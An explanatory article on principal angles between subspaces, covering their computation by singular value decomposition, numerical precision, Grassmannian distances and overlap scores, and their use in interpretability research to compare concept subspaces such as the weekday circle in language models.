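# Principal angles and subspace overlap for concepts represented by several directions

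## Concepts that occupy several directions

In linear algebra, principal angles describe how two subspaces of any dimension, such as lines or planes, lie relative to each other. A pair of lines needs one angle, a pair of planes needs two, and a pair of eight-dimensional subspaces needs eight. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, use these angles to judge whether a network represents a concept the same way at two stages of processing or in two kinds of text.

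### Activation space and the residual stream

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and at each layer the input takes the form of a list of numbers called an activation vector, or activation. If the list has d numbers, each activation is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space of that layer. The dimension d is 768 in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

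Both models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token. Each activation is therefore identified by a layer and a token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up for the token. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. Both parts take a linear function of the stream as input and add their output back to it. At any depth, the stream is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added, and whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it.

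Directions from different layers of a model can be compared because every layer reads from and adds to the same d coordinates of the residual stream. A direction at layer 8 and a direction at layer 20 are therefore vectors in the same space. Two separate models don't share coordinates in this way. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In theory, then, individual coordinates should have no special meaning. Trained models depart from this prediction, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a paper from Anthropic, tentatively attributes the departure to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. This doesn't affect comparisons based on angles, because rotating the entire space preserves the angles between any two subspaces.

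### Why one direction can be too few

Much of interpretability starts by treating a concept as a direction. Suppose past-tense and present-tense sentences have different average activations. The line from one average to the other is a candidate tense direction, and the position of a new activation along it indicates the tense. We can compare two layers by finding the direction at each and taking the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

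A concept with more than two values can need more than one direction. Three averages that do not fall on one line span a plane, and n averages can span up to n − 1 dimensions around their common centre, because their deviations from the centre add up to zero and the last one therefore follows from the others. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) averages activations for each of the seven days of the week and finds that the averages span the full six dimensions. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) reports that part of speech and other linguistic features occupy low-dimensional subspaces in ELMo and BERT, two earlier language models. These subspaces tend to have fewer dimensions in early layers, and relations between words occupy more dimensions than categories of words do. Most of the subspaces do not line up with individual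 neurons, so inspecting one coordinate at a time does not reveal them.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test for when a concept needs several dimensions. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways and examined what each group reconstructed. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, three groups represented the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

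Their test is whether a feature is reducible, meaning that some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude, and their example of parts that never occur together is breed of dog, with one direction per breed. A circle meets neither condition. However one turns the axes, a day's horizontal coordinate limits its vertical coordinate, and no straight line through the plane passes close to most of the days.

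Real activations meet these definitions only to some degree, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 directions on both conditions. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other interpretable groups, and it is still unknown how common circles like the weekday one are. By their definition, a code with one direction per part of speech would be reducible, even though it spans several dimensions. Principal angles apply to both reducible and irreducible features because they depend only on the subspace, not on how the activations are arranged within it.

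Some evidence suggests that models use these planes. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and replaced the part of the activation inside the circle's plane with the point for a different day, setting the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from another prompt. A model can also have a circle without using it to answer such questions. GPT-2 has one for weekdays but answered 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

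Estimates of how many dimensions weekdays occupy vary. The circle lies in two dimensions, but Engels and colleagues usually found it alongside a further direction for intensity, which sets the circle's radius, so they describe the whole as something like a cone in three dimensions. The averages of Gupta and colleagues span six. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace where swapping the contents between prompts changed the model's answer as expected. At the last token of the prompt, they settled on eight dimensions for weekdays, the most they allowed.

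Recent work questions whether the days of the week form a continuous circle in a model's activations. Gupta and colleagues moved early-layer activations around the circle and found that the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They interpret the circle as seven separate states in a circular arrangement. This affects what the points between Monday and Tuesday mean, but the seven states lie in the same plane under either interpretation.

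### Spans, projectors and singular values

Three terms from linear algebra make "the plane containing the states" exact. The span of a set of vectors is the set of all vectors obtained by scaling them and adding the results. For example, the span of a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (1, 1, 0) is the horizontal plane. The rank of a set of vectors is the dimension of its span, which is 2 here because c = a + b. An orthonormal basis of a subspace is a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that spans it, such as a and b for this plane.

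*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept subspace as the span of a set of vectors that an estimation method produces.

If the k columns of a matrix U with d rows are an orthonormal basis for a subspace, the projector P = UU^T sends any vector to the closest point in that subspace. Multiplying by U^T, which is U with rows and columns exchanged, gives the vector's k coordinates within the subspace, and multiplying by U turns those back into a point in the full space. For the horizontal plane, P replaces the third coordinate with zero, so (3, 4, 12) becomes (3, 4, 0). The length falls from 13 to 5, and the ratio 5/13, about 0.38, is the cosine of the angle between the vector and the plane, roughly 67 degrees. Gupta and colleagues report that in Llama-3.1-8B, the main direction along which activations vary with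 the time of day makes an angle of 88 degrees with the weekday plane, so the two are almost perpendicular.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to get an orthonormal basis from a set of vectors. It factors any matrix M as UΣV^T, which is a rotation, then a stretch along each axis, then another rotation. The amounts of stretch are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest. For the matrix with columns a, b and c, they are 1.73, 1 and 0. Only two are nonzero, which confirms that the rank is 2, and the first two columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the plane.

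Principal component analysis, or PCA, subtracts the average from a set of data points and then applies the same decomposition. The resulting directions are the principal components, ordered by how much the data vary along them. The first k components span a subspace of rank k.

### Why cosines between basis vectors fail

The example above already contains the trouble. Reading the three vectors by eye, one would choose the basis a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0). The SVD returns (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), up to sign, which is the same pair turned by 45 degrees within the plane. Now compare the two bases by cosine:

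| | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Suppose two orthonormal bases span the plane of the first two coordinates in three-dimensional space, and one is rotated 45 degrees from the other. Every cosine between a vector of one basis and a vector of the other is 0.71 in size, which looks like partial agreement, but the planes are identical. Both bases give the same projector, which sets the third coordinate to zero. If the rotation is 90 degrees instead, the first vectors of the two bases are perpendicular and their cosine is 0, even though the plane is still the same.

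Taking the highest cosine makes the opposite error and overstates the overlap. The horizontal plane and the vertical plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) share one basis vector, so their highest cosine is 1, even though their remaining directions are perpendicular. Principal angles avoid both errors because they come from the singular values of the whole table of cosines, and those values do not depend on the choice of bases. For the two bases of one plane, both singular values are 1, so both angles are zero.

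The individual axes found by PCA are especially unstable for circular concepts. Seven points evenly spaced around a circle vary equally in every direction of their plane, so PCA could return any pair of perpendicular axes in it. The weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B is close to this case, because its two components hold 13.5 and 11.5 per cent of the variance in one set of prompts from Gupta and colleagues. A modest change of prompts could rotate those axes within the plane without moving the plane. Comparing "principal component 2" at two layers by cosine might then suggest that the representation had changed when it had not.

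### When is a subspace shared?

Principal angles replace the table of cosines for judging whether a concept subspace is shared between two layers, or between two contexts such as different tasks, kinds of text or languages. Two experiments on the weekday concept show why this judgment needs care.

Engels and colleagues found two versions of the weekday plane at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, one with a sparse autoencoder and the other with a probe, a linear map fitted to the activations so that the days fell on a circle. They measured an intervention by the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the intended one, so a more negative number means more success. Both versions worked at layer 8, where the autoencoder plane scored −2.01 and the probe plane −2.58. When they used the same planes at layer 6, the autoencoder plane still scored −2.32, but the probe plane scored 0.029. The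 two versions therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether layer 6 shares the layer-8 weekday plane.

To test the effect of context, Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and read the activation at that final token. Activations for the same day had a scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius. When they swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23. The surrounding text mostly shifted all seven days together while keeping their arrangement, so it changed the ring's location far more than its plane. Leaving this shift in the data can therefore give a different subspace than removing it. A few tokens after the weekday, the ring in the same plane had shrunk to about a tenth of its size, a change that the angle between planes does not measure.

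Several further choices can change the answer:

- The summary score turns a list of angles into one number, and an average can hide a single shared direction among many unrelated ones.
- The null model fixes how much overlap unrelated subspaces would show by chance, and without it an overlap of 0.3 could be either striking or trivial.
- The sample size matters because a subspace estimated from few activations points partly in accidental directions, which lowers its overlap even with a second estimate of itself.
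- The rank decides how many directions each subspace keeps, and the weekday alone offers two, three, six and eight.
- The estimator, the procedure that turns activations into a subspace, can pick different subspaces for one concept, as Naowarat and colleagues found for gender in BERT.
- The inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles, matters because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and evening out that imbalance changes the angles.

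## Computing principal angles from a singular value decomposition

To find the first principal angle between two subspaces, pick one unit vector from each so that the angle between them is as small as possible. To find the second, repeat the search among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and continue until the smaller subspace has no directions left. In symbols, the i-th angle between subspaces X and Y satisfies

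cos θᵢ = max x^T y

where x and y range over unit vectors in X and Y, x is perpendicular to the earlier choices x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, and y is perpendicular to y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁. The angles lie between 0 and 90 degrees and never decrease along the list. Two planes in ordinary three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first angle is 0, and the second is what people usually mean by the angle between the planes.

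*Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Zhu and Knyazev, 2012) credits principal angles to Camille Jordan, who introduced them in 1875, and to Harold Hotelling, who arrived at the same quantities in statistics in 1936. The usual way to compute them comes from *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973), which replaced the step-by-step search with one matrix decomposition.

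### Why the cosines are singular values

Let the k columns of U and the l columns of V be orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. The entries of M = U^T V are the cosines of the angles between the basis vectors of one subspace and those of the other. The singular values of M are the cosines of the principal angles.

Any unit vector x in the first subspace equals Ua for some list of coordinates a, which also has length 1 because the columns of U are orthonormal. In the same way, y = Vb. The cosine between x and y is therefore x^T y = a^T M b. Now write the SVD as M = AΣB^T, with new letters because U and V already name the bases, and let α = A^T a and β = B^T b. These are the same coordinates after a rotation, so they still have length 1, and

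x^T y = σ₁α₁β₁ + σ₂α₂β₂ + … ≤ σ₁(|α₁β₁| + |α₂β₂| + …) ≤ σ₁.

The last step holds because the sum in brackets can't exceed 1 when α and β are unit vectors (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Setting α₁ = β₁ = 1 and everything else to 0 reaches the bound, so cos θ₁ = σ₁. The second pair must be perpendicular to the first, so α₁ = β₁ = 0. The first term is then zero, and the same argument gives cos θ₂ = σ₂. The remaining angles follow in the same way.

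The principal angles don't depend on the choice of orthonormal basis. Any other orthonormal basis of the first subspace has the form UR, where R is a k-by-k rotation or reflection. Using UR in place of U changes M to R^T M, which has the same singular values. Swapping the two subspaces transposes M, which doesn't change the singular values either.

### The algorithm

1. Orthonormalise. Put the vectors that span each subspace into the columns of a matrix and compute an orthonormal basis for each, U and V. A QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into orthonormal columns and a triangular matrix, does this, and so does an SVD.
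2. Multiply to get M = U^T V.
3. Decompose M and keep its min(k, l) singular values.
4. Clip the singular values to the range from 0 to 1. Rounding can produce a value such as 1.0000000000000002, which has no arccosine.
5. Take the arccosine of each.

For two eight-dimensional subspaces of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space, M is only 8 × 8, so nearly all the computation is in step 1.

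If one spanning vector in step 1 is almost a linear combination of the others, the user has to set a tolerance for keeping or dropping the tiny leftover direction. Björck and Golub point out that the problem is not well posed in this case, because an arbitrarily small change to the vectors can change the rank. Intel's *Computing principal angles between two subspaces* (2025), a recipe for users of its mathematics library, uses a QR factorisation that reorders the columns and a threshold that sets the dimension.

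### An example by hand

Take a four-dimensional space with axes e₁ to e₄. The first plane is span(e₁, e₂). The second has the orthonormal basis

v₁ = (0.683, 0.183, 0.354, 0.612)

v₂ = (0.183, 0.683, 0.354, −0.612).

With e₁ and e₂ as the columns of U, multiplying by U^T keeps the first two coordinates of each vector, so M is

| | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 0.683 | 0.183 |
| e₂ | 0.183 | 0.683 |

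The entries of this matrix correspond to angles of 47 and 79 degrees, neither of which is a principal angle. The matrix multiplies (1, 1) by 0.683 + 0.183 = 0.866 and (1, −1) by 0.683 − 0.183 = 0.5. These factors are its singular values, and their arccosines, 30 and 60 degrees, are the principal angles.

The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1, also give the closest pairs. The first pair is x₁ = (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0) and y₁ = (0.612, 0.612, 0.5, 0). The second is x₂ = (0.707, −0.707, 0, 0) and y₂ = (0.354, −0.354, 0, 0.866). Tilting one diagonal of the first plane by 30 degrees towards e₃ and the other by 60 degrees towards e₄ gives the second plane.

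Suppose someone skips step 1 and uses 2v₁ in place of v₁. The plane is the same, but the singular values become 1.47 and 0.59. Clipping reduces 1.47 to 1, and the arccosines are then 0 and 54 degrees, so the planes appear to share a direction when they do not. Clipping should correct only discrepancies about the size of rounding error. A singular value well above 1 means at least one basis was not orthonormal.

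### Canonical correlations

Hotelling's problem concerned two sets of variables measured on the same n people, such as several exam scores and several reaction times. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of the exam scores and the weighted sum of the reaction times that correlate most strongly, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each weighted sum has one value per person, so it is a vector in n-dimensional space. If every variable has a mean of zero, the correlation between two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The canonical correlations are therefore the cosines of the principal angles between the span of the exam scores and the span of the reaction times.

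Canonical correlation analysis compares spans in a space with one axis per observation. Concept subspaces lie in activation space, which has one axis per coordinate of the activation, so canonical correlation analysis of two layers' activations does not measure the principal angles between their concept subspaces. If layer 20 held an exact copy of layer 8's weekday circle in a perpendicular plane, the canonical correlations between the two circles would be 1, while both principal angles between the planes would be 90 degrees.

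In 1973, the standard way to compute canonical correlations began by forming the products A^T A, B^T B and A^T B from the data matrices. Björck and Golub objected that rounding these products loses information that no later step can recover. Their algorithm avoids this by orthonormalising the data matrices directly.

### Precision at small angles

The cosine is almost flat near zero. For a small angle θ in radians, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so an angle of 0.001 lowers the cosine below 1 by only 0.0000005. The largest number below 1 that a computer can store in the usual 64-bit format is about 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Its arccosine is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ radians, so the algorithm above cannot resolve smaller angles.

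The limit matters more in shorter formats. It is about 0.02 degrees in 32-bit arithmetic, 1.8 degrees in 16-bit half precision, and 5 degrees in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for running language models. Converting the vectors to 64 bits before step 1 removes this limit, but it can't restore digits the activations had already lost.

Björck and Golub repaired the method by computing sines, which change quickly near zero. From each column of V, subtract its projection onto the first subspace:

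G = V − UM.

The singular values of G are the sines of the principal angles, because G^T G = I − M^T M has eigenvalues 1 − cos² θᵢ = sin² θᵢ. In the example above, the columns of G are (0, 0, 0.354, 0.612) and (0, 0, 0.354, −0.612). G^T G has 0.5 on its diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 0.25 and 0.75. The sines are 0.5 and 0.866, which again give 30 and 60 degrees. A program should decompose G itself, because forming G^T G would bring back the rounding problem. V should hold the basis of the smaller subspace, or G will have extra singular values equal to 1.

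Björck and Golub tested both versions on a computer that carried about eight decimal digits. One test compared two 13-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space that share exactly one direction, so the smallest angle is 0. The computed cosine was 0.99999991, which corresponds to an angle of 0.024 degrees. The computed sine was off by at most 0.00000005, which corresponds to about 0.000003 degrees.

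The sine has the opposite weakness, since it is flat near 90 degrees. *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product* (Knyazev and Argentati, 2002) uses the cosine for angles above 45 degrees and the sine for those below. Knyazev reports in *subspace.m*, his replacement for the MATLAB function of the same name, that some versions of MATLAB's function failed for angles below about 10⁻⁸ and later ones failed close to 90 degrees.

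These functions also differ in how many angles they return. Hajek's function in Octave, a free counterpart to MATLAB, cites Knyazev and Argentati but returns only the largest angle. That angle is 90 degrees both for two planes that share a line and are otherwise perpendicular, and for two planes in which every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Comparing concept subspaces therefore requires a function that returns all the angles, such as Knyazev's *subspacea* or `subspace_angles` in the Python library SciPy.

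For subspaces estimated from activations, errors in the vectors themselves usually matter far more than rounding. Björck and Golub give a bound for these too. To first order, no principal angle moves by more than

√2 (ε_A κ(A) + ε_B κ(B)) radians,

where A and B hold the spanning vectors, ε is the relative size of the error in each, and the condition number κ is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. Orthonormal columns have κ = 1. Vectors that nearly line up have a large κ, and if κ(A) is 100, an error of 0.1 per cent in A alone could move an angle by up to 8 degrees. Rescaling a column changes κ but not the subspace, so Björck and Golub suggest giving all columns the same length before judging κ.

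### Principal vectors

The closest pairs found in this process are the principal vectors. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th columns of A and B in the SVD M = AΣB^T, then the principal vectors are xᵢ = Uaᵢ and yᵢ = Vbᵢ. They form orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, though if the dimensions differ, the larger subspace needs extra perpendicular unit vectors to complete its basis. Their main property is that each xᵢ is perpendicular to every yⱼ with j ≠ i, so in these bases the table of cosines has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. *Principal Angles Between Random Subspaces and Polynomials in Two Free Projections* (Aubrun, 2021) uses this property to define principal angles.

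Principal vectors can help interpret a comparison because they identify the directions that two layers or contexts share most closely. For example, one could project activations onto x₁ and check whether weekdays still separate there. Unlike the angles, however, the vectors are not unique. The signs of xᵢ and yᵢ can be flipped together without changing the angle, and if two angles are equal, their vectors can rotate together within the planes they span. When two weekday planes coincide, every direction in the plane is its own closest partner at 0 degrees, so the choice of first principal vector is arbitrary. When the angles are nearly equal, such as 10 and 11 degrees, a little noise could rotate their vectors substantially. It is safer to interpret a single principal vector only when its angle is well separated from the others.

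### Subspaces of different dimensions

A k-dimensional and an l-dimensional subspace have min(k, l) principal angles. If k ≠ l and all the angles are 0, the larger subspace contains the smaller one, but the two are not equal. This is likely when one study of weekdays keeps two dimensions and another keeps eight.

Knyazev, Jujunashvili and Argentati (2007), in *Angles Between Infinite Dimensional Subspaces*, make the asymmetry explicit by defining the angles from one subspace to another separately from the angles between them. From a line to a plane containing it, the only angle is 0. From the plane to the line, the angles are 0 and 90 degrees, because the plane also contains a direction perpendicular to the line. The angles between the line and the plane are those that appear in both lists, which here is only 0.

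Subspaces can also overlap just because they are large. If k + l is greater than the dimension d of the whole space, at least k + l − d of the angles must be 0. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) fine-tune language models without damaging their reasoning by restricting changes to directions that activations barely use during reasoning. They use principal angles to check whether a small sample of problems gives the same directions as 4,096 problems. For the inputs to the attention part of the first layer of Qwen2.5-3B, these directions fill 1,378 of 2,048 dimensions. Any two subspaces of that size share at least 708 dimensions, so more than half of their angles are 0 regardless of the data.

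Comparing the orthogonal complements, which contain all vectors perpendicular to each subspace, avoids this. Zhu and Knyazev note that two subspaces have the same nonzero angles between them as their complements do. Here the complements have 670 dimensions each and need not overlap.

### The spectrum of PQP

The principal angles also determine the eigenvalues of a product of projectors. Let P = UU^T and Q = VV^T be the projectors onto the two subspaces. The product PQP projects a vector onto the first subspace, then onto the second, then back onto the first. For x₁, the first projection changes nothing, the second gives y₁ scaled by cos θ₁, and the third gives x₁ scaled by cos² θ₁. The same holds for every principal vector xᵢ, so each is an eigenvector of PQP with eigenvalue cos² θᵢ.

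When k is at most l, Aubrun gives the eigenvalues of PQP as d − k zeros plus cos² θᵢ for each angle, and QPQ has the same spectrum. He also shows that the angles determine the spectrum of any symmetric expression built from P and Q by adding and multiplying, such as P + Q. This is because the whole space splits into perpendicular pieces of one or two dimensions. Each two-dimensional piece contains one pair xᵢ and yᵢ, and inside it P and Q are projections onto two lines at angle θᵢ.

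For the planes with principal angles of 30 and 60 degrees, the eigenvalues of PQP are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Their sum, 1, equals the trace of PQ (the sum of its diagonal entries). Dividing this sum by 2, the smaller of the two subspace dimensions, gives a projection overlap of 0.5.

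## Distances and overlap scores built from principal angles

Two planes at principal angles of 30 and 60 degrees have a projection overlap of 0.5, and so do two planes that share a line and are otherwise perpendicular. Any score that combines several angles into one number gives some different arrangements the same value, and the choice of score determines which ones.

### The Grassmannian

The Grassmannian Gr(k, d) is the set of all k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. For example, each point of Gr(1, 3) is a line through the origin in three-dimensional space. A distance between two such subspaces is a distance between two points of Gr(k, d).

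Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert Varieties and Distances between Subspaces of Different Dimensions*, give the dimension of the Grassmannian as k(d − k). Specifying one plane (k = 2) in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space therefore takes 8,188 numbers, but describing the relative position of two planes takes only two angles. They also show that any distance between subspaces of equal dimension that stays the same when the whole space rotates depends only on the principal angles. The distances below don't depend on d, so two planes at 30 and 60 degrees are equally far apart in 768 dimensions and in 4,096.

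*Grassmannian Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the main choices with two lines at 60 degrees. If a unit vector is drawn along each line, the arc between their tips has length π/3, or about 1.047, and the straight chord has length 1. The perpendicular distance from one tip to the other line is sin 60°, or about 0.866. For subspaces of higher dimension, each of these lengths is computed from a sum over the principal angles.

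### Distances for subspaces of equal rank

For two k-dimensional subspaces with projectors P and Q, six distances are common:

| Distance | Formula | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic | √(Σ θᵢ²) | 0 to (π/2)√k | length of the shortest rotation from one subspace to the other |
| Chordal | √(Σ sin² θᵢ) | 0 to √k | size of P − Q over all directions |
| Projection 2-norm | sin θₖ | 0 to 1 | size of P − Q in its largest direction |
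| Procrustes | 2√(Σ sin²(θᵢ/2)) | 0 to √(2k) | distance between the best-matched orthonormal bases |
| Fubini–Study | arccos(Π cos θᵢ) | 0 to π/2 | angle whose cosine is the shrinkage in volume |
| Binet–Cauchy | √(1 − Π cos² θᵢ) | 0 to 1 | sine of the Fubini–Study angle |

Here Σ means a sum over the k angles, Π means a product, and angles are in radians.

The geodesic distance, which Ye and Lim call the Grassmann distance, is the length of the path that rotates each principal vector xᵢ to its partner yᵢ through the angle θᵢ. These rotations happen in mutually perpendicular planes, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared angles.

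The chordal distance follows from the projectors. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and

‖P − Q‖_F² = tr P + tr Q − 2 tr(PQ) = 2k − 2 Σ cos² θᵢ = 2 Σ sin² θᵢ.

The chordal distance is therefore ‖P − Q‖_F divided by √2. Zhang and colleagues leave out the √2, and so does *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). For the planes with principal angles of 30 and 60 degrees, code that follows their matrix formula gives 1.41, while the sine formula gives 1.

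The Fubini–Study and Binet–Cauchy distances use the product of the cosines, which equals the absolute value of the determinant of U^T V. Projecting a shape from one subspace onto the other multiplies its volume by this product. For the planes with principal angles of 30 and 60 degrees, a unit square in one plane projects to a region of area 0.866 × 0.5 = 0.433 in the other. If any angle is 90 degrees, the projected area is zero and both distances reach their maximum, however small the other angles are.

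Names for these distances vary between authors. The names in the table mostly follow Ye and Lim, but they use "projection" for sin θₖ. Zhang and colleagues use "projection" for √(Σ sin² θᵢ) and "chordal" for the Procrustes distance, so a chordal distance quoted without a formula could be either √(Σ sin² θᵢ) or the Procrustes distance.

### Overlap scores and single angles

Projection overlap is the mean of the squared cosines of the principal angles, ‖U^T V‖_F² / k for equal ranks. It runs from 0, when every direction of one subspace is perpendicular to the other, to 1, when the subspaces are identical. It equals the average share of squared length that a random unit vector in the first subspace keeps when projected onto the second, so an overlap of 0.5 means that the projection keeps half of the squared length on average.

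Overlap and chordal distance contain the same information, because overlap = 1 − (chordal distance)²/k. Similarly, the mean cosine equals 1 − (Procrustes distance)²/(2k). The mean cosine and the overlap both range from 0 to 1, but the mean cosine is usually higher because the overlap averages squared cosines, and squaring lowers any cosine strictly between 0 and 1. Two planes whose principal angles are both 60 degrees have a mean cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.25.

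Without the division by k, the sum of squared cosines is the projection kernel. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) write it as tr(PQ), the dot product of the two projectors flattened into vectors. It ranges from 0 to k. If both subspaces are spanned by vectors from the same orthonormal basis, the kernel equals the number of basis vectors they share. At intermediate angles, it no longer counts shared directions. For example, two planes whose principal angles are both 45 degrees have a kernel of 1 but share no line.

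Yamagiwa and colleagues used the kernel to compare attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer, in GPT-2 small. Each head reads from and writes to the residual stream through weight matrices that span 64 of its 768 dimensions. An older measure, the Composition Score, multiplies the weight matrices of two heads and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices, so directions with large weights count more. The kernel uses projectors, which give every direction in a subspace equal weight. The two measures ranked all pairs of heads similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89 for three kinds of connection. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations were −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19, so the overall similarity came from the less closely related pairs.

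Two other summaries are the smallest and median principal angles, both between 0 and 90 degrees. The smallest angle measures the closest match between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. A few extreme angles barely affect the median. If two eight-dimensional subspaces share three directions and are otherwise perpendicular, their smallest angle is 0, their median angle is 90 degrees and their overlap is 0.375.

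### Three pairs of planes with the same overlap

The following table compares three pairs of planes:

| | 0° and 90° | 30° and 60° | 45° and 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection overlap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chordal distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median angle | 45° | 45° | 45° |
| Geodesic distance | 1.57 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Procrustes distance | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| Mean cosine | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Projection 2-norm | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
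| Fubini–Study distance | 1.57 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Binet–Cauchy distance | 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Smallest angle | 0° | 30° | 45° |

Projection overlap, chordal distance and median angle are the same for all three pairs, so they can't be used to tell whether a concept kept one direction exactly and replaced the other between two layers, or tilted evenly in both directions. The difference matters for interpretability because a direction that was kept works equally well at both layers, whereas after an even tilt no direction does.

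The geodesic distance separates the pairs, but it ranks the planes that share a line as the furthest apart. It squares the angles before adding them, so one angle of 90 degrees contributes twice as much to the sum as two angles of 45 degrees together. Ranking by the smallest angle reverses this order. Both orders are valid, because the geodesic distance measures how much rotation it takes to make the planes coincide, while the smallest angle measures how close they come to sharing a direction.

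Zhang and colleagues give an example of two planes in three-dimensional space with principal angles of 0 and 85.4 degrees. The geodesic and Fubini–Study distances are both 1.491, and the chordal and Binet–Cauchy distances are both 0.997. The distances in each pair are always equal when only one angle is nonzero. The overlap is 0.503, even though the planes are close to perpendicular in the everyday sense, because the line they must share contributes 1 to the sum of squared cosines.

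### Subspaces of unequal rank

Most of these distances assume that both subspaces have k dimensions, so comparing subspaces of different ranks needs a further convention.

Let A have dimension k and B have a larger dimension l. One way to define the distance between them is to find the k-dimensional subspace of B closest to A and measure its distance from A. Another is to find the l-dimensional subspace containing A that is closest to B and measure its distance from B. Ye and Lim prove that both distances equal √(θ₁² + … + θₖ²), the geodesic formula applied to the k principal angles between A and B.

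Their argument uses the principal vectors. The vectors y₁, …, yₖ span a k-dimensional subspace of B whose angles with A are θ₁, …, θₖ. No k-dimensional subspace of B is closer to A, because dropping columns from a matrix can't raise its singular values, so restricting to part of B can't make any angle smaller. For the other distance, the argument takes an orthonormal basis of B that includes y₁, …, yₖ and replaces each yᵢ with xᵢ. The new basis spans a subspace that contains A, and its angles with B are θ₁, …, θₖ and l − k zeros. The same proof works for the other distances in the first table.

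The common value is zero exactly when one subspace contains the other, so it doesn't behave like an ordinary distance. If the weekday plane and the month plane are perpendicular, each is at distance 0 from the four-dimensional span that contains both, yet the planes are 2.22 apart. A map or clustering of layers based on such distances could place unrelated subspaces together when their ranks differ.

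Ye and Lim restore the usual properties by setting the l − k missing angles to 90 degrees. The chordal distance then becomes

√(|k − l| + Σ sin² θᵢ) = √(max(k, l) − ‖U^T V‖_F²),

which machine-learning researchers had already been using as the symmetric directional distance. A plane inside an eight-dimensional subspace is now √6, or 2.45, away from it. The same change makes the projection 2-norm, Fubini–Study and Binet–Cauchy distances useless for unequal ranks, since a single angle of 90 degrees puts all three at their maximum.

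Overlap scores involve the same choice. Projection overlap divides ‖U^T V‖_F² by min(k, l), so the plane inside the eight-dimensional subspace scores 1. Dividing by max(k, l) instead gives 0.25. Two eight-dimensional subspaces that share two directions and are otherwise perpendicular also score 0.25, so the ranks have to be reported with the score.

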